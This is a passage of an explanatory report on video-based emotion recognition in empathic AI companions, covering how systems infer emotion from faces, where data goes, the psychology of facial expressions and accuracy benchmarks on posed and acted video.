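# Privacy risks of video-based emotion recognition in empathic AI systems

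## What is video-based emotion recognition, and how do empathic AI systems use it?

Video-based emotion recognition automatically estimates a person's emotional state from camera footage, mostly from the face and sometimes also from gesture or posture. An empathic AI system is an assistant, companion or avatar that estimates its user's emotional state in this way during a conversation and adapts its replies to match. If the user looks upset, for example, it might use a gentler tone or ask what happened. The service provider is the company that runs the system and handles its users' video.

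In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rosalind Picard proposed computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions, and argued that it would help computers assist people better. Her book of the same title followed in 1997. In another MIT report, *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, she described how a computer could find out how a user feels, either by letting the user report it or by sensing the user's expression as it happens. Camera-based systems depend on sensing, which takes no effort from the user and can happen without the user noticing. Picard also co-founded Affectiva, a company that measures emotion, according to MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind W. Picard*. In May 2026, iMotions (2026), a firm that makes software for behaviour research, released Affectiva's facial emotion software for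 Android apps.

Companion robots are the most visible products that now use a camera this way. An'an, a robot panda, analyses facial expressions together with tone of voice, according to Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's page *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026). *Inside Colin Angle’s bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) describes the "familiar", a bear-like walking robot the size of a small dog that interprets its owner's face, gestures and tone. It does not speak, but it might greet its owner excitedly or keep its distance. It is due on sale in 2027.

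Other companies sell emotion recognition as a component that customers can build into their own companions. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* takes live camera frames from a developer's app and returns scores for the faces in them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* describes a service for building live agents, with an optional avatar. The service accepts sound and video, and its "affective dialog" feature adapts the style of its replies to the user's expression. Google does not specify whether this feature uses the face or only the voice. Such ambiguity is common in this market because plenty of emotion sensing works without a camera. For example, the business outlet 第一财经 reported in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026) that exhibitors at a Chinese AI conference showed machines that infer mood from speech.

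Developers have some reason to think users like empathic responses. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mehdi Arjmand and colleagues in which a humanoid robot interviewed 18 people about past episodes of pain. Participants whose robot acknowledged their feelings, based on their words and facial expressions, rated it higher on empathy and trust than those whose robot gave only neutral signs of listening. However, a human operator was steering the conversation, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of acknowledgement than about what a fully automatic system can do.

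### From a camera frame to an emotion label

The classic method runs several small models in sequence, each with one job. The first step is to find the face. In the free toolkit *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a detection network draws a box around each face, assigns a confidence score, and straightens the image so that the face is always in roughly the same position for later steps.

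The software then locates the face's landmarks, a fixed set of points such as the corners of the eyes and points along the outline of the lips. Standard training sets have 68 or 98 landmarks labeled on each face. For each landmark, the network produces a heatmap, a grid showing the probability that the point lies at each position, and the software takes the probability-weighted average of the positions as the coordinate. The resulting coordinates give a sparse outline of the moving face, without skin or hair.

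Developers can then take one of two approaches. The first is to estimate action units, the individual visible movements numbered in the Facial Action Coding System, such as a lowered brow (action unit 4) or a raised lip corner (action unit 12). *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting whether a unit is present from grading its strength, which researchers do on a scale from 0 to 5. Action units describe only movement. People may raise their lip corners because they are delighted, embarrassed or being polite, so a further rule or model has to turn a combination of units into an emotion. The second approach is to train a neural network on labelled examples to predict emotion directly from the cropped picture. Hu and colleagues mix the two approaches. A network extracts general features from the crop, the software joins them to the landmarks, and separate small modules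 then calculate action units, gaze direction and an emotion.

Video-based emotion recognition systems usually output emotion in one of two forms. The first is a label such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. These labels come from basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions each have a characteristic facial expression, which the next section examines. The second is a pair of numbers, typically between -1 and 1, for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). These numbers can describe moods that none of the labels fit, but they can fail to separate anger from fear, since both have low valence and high arousal.

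A label system normally starts with a raw score *z* for each emotion and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all the emotions on the list. The probabilities always add up to one, even for a face that fits nothing on the list. If the list doesn't include boredom or physical discomfort, a bored or uncomfortable user is labeled neutral, sad, or whatever else scores highest.

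Single frames are also unreliable, because a mouth halfway through a syllable can resemble surprise. Stacchio and colleagues connected a commercial program called FaceReader to a chatbot and found FaceReader's raw output noisy and unstable over time, so their software averages it and discards missing or contradictory values. Averaging over a longer window makes the estimate steadier but slower to react, and it flattens brief expressions.

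In the last step, the dialogue system receives the estimate. Stacchio and colleagues translate the numbers into words, combining ranges of valence and arousal with ordinary emotion terms, and insert these into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives along with the user's message. The model needs no retraining. The user sees what looks like an ordinary chat window. A supervisor starts and stops the face analysis from a separate control panel, and the designers wanted to keep FaceReader's interface out of the user's sight. The five users in the pilot knew about the camera, but users of a consumer app with the same design would have very few clues that anything besides their typed text was shaping the answers.

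### Models that watch the video themselves

A newer method does away with the chain. A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text, and it can describe a person's state without any separate emotion module. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, give the general scheme. The developer supplies a sample X, which may contain frames, sound and words, and a written instruction Q. Encoders convert the frames and the sound into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside text. The model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing at each step

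r(i) = argmax π(r | X, Q, R(<i)),

that is, the token *r* to which the model π gives the highest probability, considering the recording, the instruction and everything it has written so far.

A general model can respond with a single label or with a sentence such as "she is smiling, though she keeps looking away and her voice has gone flat". The small specialised models of the classic method have a fixed list of outputs, which their developers chose before training. A general model is not limited to such a list, and anyone who can edit its instruction can ask a new question about the same footage. Zhang and colleagues report that general models still handle emotion less well than other tasks on images and sound unless developers train them for it. Some researchers therefore combine the methods, giving the general model facial geometry and action units as hints.

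*EmAvatar* (2026) applies the scheme to an avatar. A multimodal language model receives the user's words, speech and face video, recognises the emotion, and replies with text, voice and a talking face. The input also includes the text, audio and video of each earlier utterance in the conversation, so footage from the first minute can still be part of the input twenty minutes in.

The loss of the separate module matters a good deal for privacy. A classic pipeline produces its emotion label at a known place in the code, where an engineer can log, block or delete it. A vision-language model in live conversation may never write down the user's emotion. The estimate then arguably exists only as a gentler reply, and it is hard to see how a service provider could show it to a user who asked for it or erase it separately. But a provider that keeps the video can generate a written description from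 it at any time.

### One frame through TANDE

In *TANDE*, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026) describe their design in enough detail to trace where the data goes. TANDE, named after the Kreyol word for "listen", is an avatar that talks with young adults about stressful events. The researchers tested it at Cornell University with 36 people aged 18 to 25, in conversations averaging seven and a half minutes.

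Suppose a participant looks down while describing a bad week. The webcam captures about five frames a second, or some 2,250 in an average conversation, and one of them shows this moment. At first the frame is an ordinary colour picture in the web browser's memory, showing the room and anyone who walks through it. Whoever controls the computer could hold the picture, and in the study that computer was a laptop the researchers provided. Whoever wrote the page's code could also hold it, because they can make the code send the picture elsewhere. Gedeus and colleagues released their code, so outsiders can check what it does, but users of a commercial product mostly have to trust the provider.

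The browser then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and turns it grey. If a face detector is available, the browser crops the image to the face. Otherwise, the network receives the whole frame as a tiny picture of a person in a room. Either way, the image has 4,096 brightness values, compared with 921,600 values in a 640-by-480 colour frame. At this stage, it is still a picture of the participant and remains on the laptop.

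A neural network called FER+, also running in the browser, converts those values into eight probabilities, for neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and contempt. This creates new data that the camera did not record, an estimate of how the participant feels. TANDE passes on only the top label, so a face that scores 0.30 for sadness and 0.28 for neutral yields the same word as a face that scores 0.95 for sadness.

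TANDE then sends the emotion label "sadness" from the laptop to GPT-4o-mini, a language model that runs on OpenAI's servers, in a prompt that also contains the recent conversation. The face analysis sends no video to a server, which is why Gedeus and colleagues call it privacy-preserving. But OpenAI still receives the conclusion drawn from the video, along with the participant's own account of the bad week, and a reader would learn more from that conclusion than from most of the frames. The model returns a reply with instructions for the avatar's facial expression and animation. The reply text then goes to a second company, ElevenLabs, which turns it into speech, so if the reply mentions that the participant seems sad, ElevenLabs receives that too.

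Gedeus and colleagues do not describe averaging emotion readings over time, and the avatar replies when the participant clicks a button to end a turn. The "current" emotion may therefore come from a fraction of a second around the click, when the participant has stopped talking and is looking for the button. The paper also contradicts itself about the avatar's nods and murmurs of "mhm". According to one passage, the detected emotion informs their timing, but according to another, it affects only the content of replies. The second account fits the mechanism better, since the nods occur about every seven seconds, with some random variation.

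The experiment compared a still avatar, a nodding one, and one that nodded and murmured, and found no significant difference in rapport, empathy or engagement. All three used the emotion label in the same way, so the experiment did not test whether the conversations would have been any worse with the camera off. That comparison would be more useful for weighing the privacy risk.

Other systems divide the work differently.

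| System | Where the face analysis runs | What goes to a server | Form of the emotion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANDE, by Gedeus and colleagues | The browser | Emotion label and conversation text | One of eight words |
| Empathic Prompting, by Stacchio and colleagues | FaceReader, on the client side | Chat text and averaged emotion values | Valence, arousal and emotion terms in the prompt |
| Expression Measurement API, by Hume AI | Hume AI's cloud | Camera frames as JPEG images | 48 expression scores and 27 facial-action scores per face |
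| Gemini Live API, by Google Cloud | Google's cloud, if the face counts at all | Sound and one camera frame a second | Perhaps only the tone of the reply |
| The familiar, as Crowe describes it | The robot | Nothing for the analysis, according to its maker | A signal to the robot's behaviour software |

By default, Hume AI's service scores the two largest faces in a frame, though developers can change this setting. It can therefore give 48 expression scores to someone sitting next to the user who has never opened the app. Hume AI does not store the scores in its record of each session and advises developers to save what they need, so the developer may end up holding them.

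### Emotion, identity and whose feeling the label describes

Face recognition identifies whose face is in a picture, while emotion recognition estimates a person's emotional state and can do so for a stranger. LilMilo, a pet robot from Ecovacs, recognises the faces of its owner and up to five registered friends, but the seven emotions its maker advertises are the robot's own moods. TANDE recognises eight emotions in people without trying to identify the person.

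In practice, emotion recognition is less clearly separate from identifying people. Hu and colleagues extract facial features with a network that was first trained on face recognition, which they then adapted to expressions. A service provider also rarely needs face recognition to know whose emotion it has estimated, because the user has usually signed in. In the system of Stacchio and colleagues, the supervisor sets a separate log folder for each user.

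Input data, such as video frames, face crops and landmarks, should also be distinguished from emotion inferences, which are the labels, scores or written descriptions the system produces about a person. Deleting the input does not delete the inferences, so a promise not to store video does not cover them. Inferences are also far smaller and easier to keep. TANDE's 2,250 labels from one conversation would fit in a few kilobytes. Wu and colleagues' toolkit can save its results as a spreadsheet or PDF report, write them to a database, or stream them to other applications. These features are convenient for researchers, but they would give a company a lasting emotional record of its users.

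An inference may represent felt emotion, which is what the person experiences, or perceived emotion, which is what observers think the person feels. Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking the person. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025), a dataset from 73 participants in simulated dialogues, is one of the few that label felt, perceived and expressed emotion separately. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey, lists 13 datasets with labels only from outside observers and six that combine these with other methods such as self-report. According to the survey, self-reports can also be inaccurate because people exaggerate, understate and misremember.

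*The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives practical reasons why observers' labels dominate: hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, several annotators can label the same clip, and annotators work from outward behaviour alone, as the model will have to. Commercial systems also rely on observers' judgments. Hume AI's *About the Science* describes the company's 48 facial outputs as dimensions of meaning that people reliably attribute to expressions. This is a careful definition of perceived emotion, but an app built on the scores may well present them to its users as feelings.

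TANDE's network was trained on pictures that ten annotators had each labelled, and it learned to predict how their votes were distributed across emotions. The people in the pictures were not asked what they felt. If the network gives a frame a 0.6 probability of sadness, that means roughly that six in ten such annotators would have chosen "sadness" for that picture.

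## Do faces show what people feel?

The annotators who labelled the pictures used to train TANDE's network voted on what each face seemed to show. Their votes may not match what the people in the pictures felt. Psychologists have studied whether faces show what people feel since the 1920s by provoking emotions in laboratories and recording people's faces, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

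### One emotion, one expression?

Basic emotion theory offers the simplest answer. Its supporters hold that each basic emotion evolved to serve a particular function and has its own facial signal and bodily changes. According to van Heijst and colleagues (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Most experiments also include surprise.

The American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues described the facial signals of emotion as combinations of action units. In their account, an angry person lowers the brows, raises the upper eyelids, and tightens the lids and lips (action units 4, 5, 7 and 23). A happy person raises the cheeks and the corners of the lips (6 and 12), which researchers call a Duchenne smile. A surprised person raises the brows, widens the eyes and lets the jaw drop.

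Supporters of the theory don't expect the whole pattern every time. They treat it as a prototype and attribute departures from it to other causes, such as suppression or display rules (social conventions about which feelings to show). But they still assume that an observer can diagnose the emotion from a core pattern.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on behalf of people who want to use it, such as technology companies and courts. They begin with the direction of the inference. A psychologist who makes people angry and films them is measuring p(scowl | anger), the probability of a scowl given anger. An app that sees a scowl needs the reverse, p(anger | scowl). Barrett and colleagues argue that this reverse inference is sound only if an expression passes several tests:

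- **Reliability:** people who feel the emotion usually make the expression.
- **Specificity:** people rarely make the expression when they feel something else, or nothing in particular.
- **Generalisability:** both of these hold across cultures and situations, including outside the laboratory.

For reliability and specificity, they use cut-offs from earlier work. Rates of 70 to 90% count as strong support, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. Their fourth requirement, validity, is that the person really was in the emotional state in question. Experiments almost never establish this, because nobody has a measure of emotion that works without human judgement. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance (a measure of sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly compare faces with self-reports.

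Barrett and colleagues graded the main kinds of evidence as follows.

| Kind of study | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in industrialised countries, spontaneous expressions | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in industrialised countries, expressions posed on request | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneous expressions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Babies and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
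| Observers in industrialised countries, choosing an emotion word from a short list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Observers in industrialised countries, using their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

Facial expressions are related to emotion, despite the "weak" grade in the top row. In the pooled laboratory results, people made the expected face, such as smiling when happy or scowling when angry, more often than chance for every emotion except fear. But most of the time they did something else with their faces.

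The "unknowns" in the specificity column are a more serious gap, because most experimenters never report how often people make the "angry" face when they aren't angry. Where researchers have looked, they have found plenty of overlap. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which participants smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one. The commentary *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* concludes that no single study shows the Duchenne smile, which many psychologists took for the mark of real happiness, to be solely a sign of felt pleasure.

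Studies of observers received the highest grades, which matters for companies that train software on labels from human annotators. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady, who pooled 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people. Observers picked the expected word for faces from their own culture between about 72% of the time (fear) and 93% (happiness). However, 95% of the studies used posed faces, and all but four made participants choose from a list, which limited the emotions they could name. When other experimenters offered more options, participants readily described scowling faces as determined or puzzled. High agreement among annotators is therefore good evidence that they share a convention about faces, but very little evidence of what the person in the picture felt, since that person was posing in most of these studies.

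Generalisability is the least tested of the three. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers have instead shown such people photographs of faces. For example, the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fearful looks threatening to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. Several of these groups could still tell pleasant from unpleasant expressions, so broad judgements of faces may generalise better across cultures than specific ones. Expressions also vary with the situation. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile. Whether winners were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

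### How often does the predicted expression appear?

The best single estimate of reliability comes from Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They ran three meta-analyses of studies that had measured both emotion and the face for the six classic emotions, using random-effects models, which allow the true effect size to differ between studies.

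In their first analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols counted only full expressions, with every predicted movement present, that researchers had coded with the Facial Action Coding System. These expressions accompanied the emotion 13% of the time on average. In the second, they also accepted partial expressions and other coding systems, and the average rose to 23%. In the third, they tested whether stronger feelings go with stronger expressions and found an average correlation of .30. Across the analyses, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied considerably between samples, which they take as a sign that the relationship is more complicated than one signal per emotion.

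*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviews experiments emotion by emotion. In one, participants left the laboratory and found themselves in a room that had not been there before. Each part of the surprise expression appeared in 21 to 33% of them. Across studies, at most 7.6% of people showed all three parts. In another experiment, schoolchildren lost a game and a prize to a cheating opponent, and on average 4% of them showed an angry face. In a third, people watched a frightening film, and 18% showed at least one component of the fear expression, but none showed the complete expression.

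A correlation of .30 means that differences in facial expression account for about 9% (.30 squared) of the variation in how strongly people say they feel. If expression intensity and reported feeling both follow a bell curve, someone guessing from the expression alone whether a person's feeling is stronger or weaker than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

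Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to one and a half times as large as a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects found by earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses left out studies that follow the same person across several emotional moments, and did not count studies of amusement as studies of happiness. They expect that including both would have made the association even larger.

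The two readings don't really conflict over the data. Social psychologists mostly study averages over many people, and by that standard .30 is a respectable finding. An empathic AI system has to judge one user at one moment, so the relevant standard is how often its guess would be right. On Durán and Fernández-Dols's reading, a calm face is almost no evidence of what a user feels, because most people who feel angry or sad don't show the predicted expression. On Witkower and colleagues' reading, a visible expression is real evidence and should shift the estimate. Both can be true of the same user, but neither justifies a statement such as "you are angry" based on one look.

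The correlation of .30 may also be somewhat too low because of measurement error, which neither abstract mentions. People report their feelings imprecisely and coders make mistakes about faces, and both kinds of error weaken a correlation. If, for example, self-reports had a reliability of .7 and facial coding .8, the standard correction would divide .30 by the square root of .7 × .8, which gives .40. That would raise the shared variance from 9% to 16%, still leaving most of the variation in feelings unexplained by facial expressions.

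### One person over time, and many people at once

The objection about studies of the same person deserves more weight than it usually gets, since an AI companion may talk with one user for months. Studies that compare different people mix up the link between feeling and face with stable differences in how expressive people are. Comparing each person with herself removes those differences, and Reisenzein and colleagues regard this within-person correlation as the most informative measure.

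Seven studies found high average within-person correlations between amusement and smiling or laughing, from .56 to .73. With a correlation of .65, a guess based on smiling or laughing about whether a person finds a moment funnier than usual would be right almost three times in four. So Witkower and colleagues have a point about the omission, at least for amusement.

The other emotions mostly correlate less strongly with facial expression. In one study, pleasure at pictures correlated with activity in the smiling muscle at .04 for men and .36 for women. In video-coded experiments, the correlation was .20 to .35 for disgust and .46 for surprise, though only one study measured surprise this way. Reisenzein and colleagues had one experiment on anger and fear, in which people imagined upsetting scenes, and the correlation was .19 for anger and about .1 or less for fear. Results for sadness varied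 widely. One study of people watching films found .74, while three other relevant studies ranged from about .10 to .40. A system that tracks one person's laughter is more reliable than one that tracks her anger. This is awkward because the situations in which a company would most like to notice a user's state tend to involve distress.

Facial expressions predict feelings much better when averaged over many people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, largely from North America, Europe and Japan, who reacted to 2,185 short videos and reported what they felt. Cowen works at Hume AI, which sells expression measurement. The researchers used the recorded faces to predict how each video made people feel on average. With one person's recording, the correlation was .26 in the United States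 and .14 in Japan. With the averaged faces of many viewers, it was .70 and .80.

This result means that a film studio could learn a good deal from the faces of a whole test audience, but the same method might not work on one viewer, which is all an empathic AI system ever has. The study also predicted what the typical viewer felt about the video rather than what each person felt, so the .26 does not directly measure how well a face reveals its owner's feeling. Cowen and colleagues say that this remains hard to determine, because they don't know how reliable the individual self-reports are.

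The study also compared expressions across cultures. A statistical model trained on American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of .01. The correlation rose to .67 after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tend to move their faces. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Cowen and colleagues conclude that expressions mean much the same thing in both places and differ mainly in intensity. That is plausible, but the Japanese sample had only 61 participants, and the researchers told everyone to use their faces expressively, which people at home have no reason to do. Either way, an observer who doesn't know how expressive a person normally is can mistake reserve for a lack of feeling.

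### What the theorists still disagree about

There are three competing explanations for these results, and defenders of each answered the same questions in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* (2015). Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defended basic emotion theory. Alan Fridlund defended the behavioural ecology view, which holds that people use their faces to influence others, so they may smile to invite or scowl to warn whatever they feel. James Russell defended psychological constructionism, which holds that people assemble each emotion from learned concepts and more general ingredients, such as pleasantness and arousal. Constructionists therefore see no reason to expect one fixed facial expression per emotion. Barrett is also a constructionist, which is relevant when reading her review.

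Much of the dispute is about why the predicted expression is so often missing. A basic emotion theorist can reply that laboratory emotions are too weak to reach the face, or that participants hide them. Reisenzein and colleagues considered both explanations and judged that neither can account for the gap. Hiding is difficult to rule out completely, however, because a person who knows that a camera is running may restrain herself even when she is alone. But if anger may come with a scowl, a smile or a blank look, and the theorist can always explain the difference afterwards by a display rule, the theory no longer helps an observer to diagnose anger.

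The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest about whether a camera can detect emotion from a face. One can believe that humans evolved a fear system and still doubt that an observer can tell from a face that someone is afraid. Keltner and Cordaro have written that no one-to-one match exists between particular muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. In a study co-authored with Keltner, Cowen and colleagues argue against constructionism on several points but also reject the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of underlying states. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online review of Barrett's popular book, similarly argues that she and Ekman contradict each other much less than they seem to think.

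### From a scowl to a probability of anger

How much a single expression is worth depends on specificity and on how common the emotion is, and Bayes' rule puts these together with reliability. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that a woman scowls in 30% of the moments when she is angry and in 5% of all other moments, and that she is angry 5% of the time. The 30% is on the generous side for a laboratory result. Then

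p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.0625 = 0.24.

Suppose a woman is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments. She scowls in 30 of those and in 95 of the 1,900 moments when she is not angry, so only 30 of her 125 scowls, or 24%, occur when she is angry. A system that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong in 76% of its reports and would miss 70 of her 100 angry moments. A scowl is still evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 24%, but a woman who has just been told that she seems angry will care more about how often the system is wrong.

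If she scowled every time she was angry, the probability that a scowl meant anger would still be only 51%, because she would still scowl 95 times when she was not angry. If she instead scowled in just 1% of the moments when she was not angry, the probability would be 61%, even if she still scowled in only 30% of her angry moments. So the false-alarm rate, which most experimenters do not report, matters more here than reliability, which most of the dispute is about.

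Context enters the same formula by changing how likely anger was before the scowl, or how many other reasons there are for scowling. Throughout the table below, she scowls in 30% of her angry moments.

| Situation | Probability of anger beforehand | Scowls when not angry | Probability of anger after a scowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary moment | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| In the middle of a quarrel | 40% | 5% | 80% |
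| Working on a hard task | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| Reading a menu without her glasses | 5% | 30% | 5% |

Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes an experiment by Barrett and others that used 604 photographs of professional actors, each acting out a detailed scene. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The descriptions contained no emotion words, so they didn't prompt the actors to make stereotyped expressions. One group of 839 volunteers rated the emotion in the written scenes alone, 842 people rated the faces alone, and 845 people rated the faces together with the scenes. The ratings of the pairs followed the scenes far more than the faces. Because volunteers were judging actors' performances, the experiment concerns perceived emotion. It shows that human observers, whose judgements supply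 the training labels, rely heavily on information that a cropped picture of a face leaves out.

An empathic AI system gets some context from the user's words, but it lacks most other context. It may not know that the user is squinting at a recipe, slept badly, or has just hung up on her brother.

Newer work applies the specificity test to pleasant feelings, which earlier researchers mostly grouped together as happiness. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 to recall times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, from gratitude to schadenfreude. Participants told these stories alone to a camera, then picked the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly, which produced 3,541 clips. The researchers coded facial movements in the clips with FaceReader software and kept only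 the 10 movements on which it agreed well enough with a trained human coder.

They then tested whether any movement was more common in one emotion than across the whole set. For five emotions, including admiration and awe, they found none. Nine had a distinguishing movement other than a smile, such as a raised chin for determination. For the remaining eight, including amusement and elation, the distinguishing movements included smiling. Some emotions shared the same pattern. Tenderness and triumph, for example, both came with raised cheeks and raised lip corners, so those movements alone could not show which of the two a person felt.

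The differences were also small, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge. The clearest was the raised cheek in amusement, which appeared in 90% of amusement clips, 28% more often than in the clips overall (about 70%). If all 22 emotions are equally likely, the chance that a clip shows amusement is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. By Bayes' rule, seeing a raised cheek increases that chance by the same 28%, to 5.8%. Comparing amusement only with anger or grief would give a much larger increase, so a camera may well separate pleasant moments from unpleasant ones better than it separates one pleasant emotion from another. But the participants chose these clips as their own most expressive moments, and an ordinary few seconds of conversation would probably give a camera less evidence.

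## How accurate are current systems on video of real people?

When a company advertises 95% accuracy, its system's answers matched a list of correct answers 95% of the time. That figure means little without knowing where the list came from. Researchers get these lists in three ways.

Some studies ask people to pose. If a researcher tells an actor to look frightened, "fear" is the correct answer for that recording. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, software built on Apple's face-tracking tools identified the requested emotion in 68.3% of recordings, compared with between 52% and 65% for three human raters. The software was better than the raters at identifying the requested emotion, but the people in the recordings didn't have to feel it.

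Other researchers measure perceived emotion by asking observers what emotion a recording seems to show and taking the average or most common answer. This method suits footage of everyday life, and it produced the votes used to train TANDE's network.

Researchers can also ask the person in the recording how they felt, but few datasets include such self-reports. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) knew of only two speech datasets whose speakers had rated their own valence and arousal.

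### What the scores mean

Recall for an emotion is the share of its examples that the system finds. If 100 clips show fear and the system labels 40 of them "fear", its recall for fear is 40%. Precision is the share of the system's "fear" labels that are right. If it used the label 50 times and was right 40 times, its precision is 80%. The F1 score combines the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

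which gives 53% here. F1 is low whenever either part is low.

Researchers average recall over all the emotions in two ways. Weighted average recall weights each emotion by its number of clips, which makes it equal to ordinary accuracy, the share of all clips the system got right. Unweighted average recall counts every emotion equally. If 70 of 100 clips show neutral faces and six other emotions have five clips each, a program that always answers "neutral" gets a weighted recall of 70% and an unweighted recall of 14%.

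Precision also depends on how common an emotion is, and test sets usually contain far more anger than daily life does. If 71% of a system's anger reports are correct on a test set where one clip in six shows anger, only 20% may be correct for a user who is angry one moment in fifty.

Valence and arousal are numbers, so researchers compare them with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

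Here r is the ordinary correlation between the system's ratings and the reference ratings, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. The CCC is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike r, it penalises a constant error. For example, if a system's valence scores rise and fall exactly with the reference ratings but are always 0.3 too low, r is still 1, but the CCC is only .67 when both sets have a standard deviation of 0.3.

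### From posed photographs to acted video

The most complete recent comparison covers eleven systems. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, tested five neural networks built for facial expressions, five vision-language models and version 10 of FaceReader, the commercial program that Stacchio and colleagues connected to their chatbot. They used four collections:

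- WSEFEP has 210 photographs of 30 Polish actors, whom its makers picked from 120 applicants. Independent judges rated the pictures, and the makers kept those with the strongest and purest expressions.
- ADFES has recordings of 22 Dutch-born people. The researchers used only still images from the peak of each expression.
- RAVDESS has clips of 24 professional actors speaking in a studio, three to five seconds long.
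- CREMA-D has 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking 12 set sentences at several intensities.

In all four, the correct answer is the emotion the actor meant to show. For the two video collections, the systems labelled each frame separately, and the most frequent label became the answer for the clip. Like averaging over time, this method hides brief expressions.

The table gives the percentage of recordings that each system labelled correctly.

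| System | WSEFEP (photos) | ADFES (photos) | RAVDESS (video) | CREMA-D (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 96.2 | 98.7 | 36.8 | 14.9 |
| DAN, a neural network trained on the AffectNet picture collection | 86.7 | 90.9 | 60.5 | 48.7 |
| DAN, trained on the RAF-DB picture collection | 77.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| FaceLLM, a vision-language model trained on faces | 74.8 | 78.4 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
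| BLIP-2, a general vision-language model | 38.1 | 36.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 73.6 | 74.7 | 45.0 | 36.1 |

Noldus, the company that makes FaceReader, reports 98.7% for ADFES and 97.2% for WSEFEP, so its own figures hold up almost exactly. They just don't carry over to people who are talking. (The paper's abstract describes an average fall from about 72% to below 30%, which doesn't match its own tables.)

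FaceReader's score on CREMA-D is somewhat suspect. It got 14.9%, while guessing among the collection's six emotions would give about 17%. Even for happiness, its F1 was 27, compared with 62 to 81 for the other ten systems and 84 for FaceReader itself on RAVDESS. The researchers joined the clips into one long file before running FaceReader, then matched its output to the individual clips. A timing error in the matching could have attached labels to the wrong clips. The researchers checked for failures to detect faces and judged them negligible, but they don't discuss timing for FaceReader.

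Other researchers have also found this drop in accuracy. In one test that Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite, FaceReader 8 scored 97% on posed portraits and 31% on a less controlled set. In another, eight commercial tools scored between 48% and 62% on 937 videos.

The DAN network scored 7 to 10 points higher on every collection when trained on AffectNet than when trained on RAF-DB. Both are large sets of pictures from the internet, and the audit discussed below examined the contents of both.

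#### Good at smiles, poor at fear

The eleven systems' F1 scores for happiness averaged above 99 on the photographs, but 81 on the RAVDESS videos and 65 on the CREMA-D videos. For anger, they averaged 28 on RAVDESS and 17 on CREMA-D, and for fear, 20 and 14. SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, scored zero for fear on all four collections. FaceLLM scored 48 and 46 for fear on the two video collections, but only 6 and 10 for anger.

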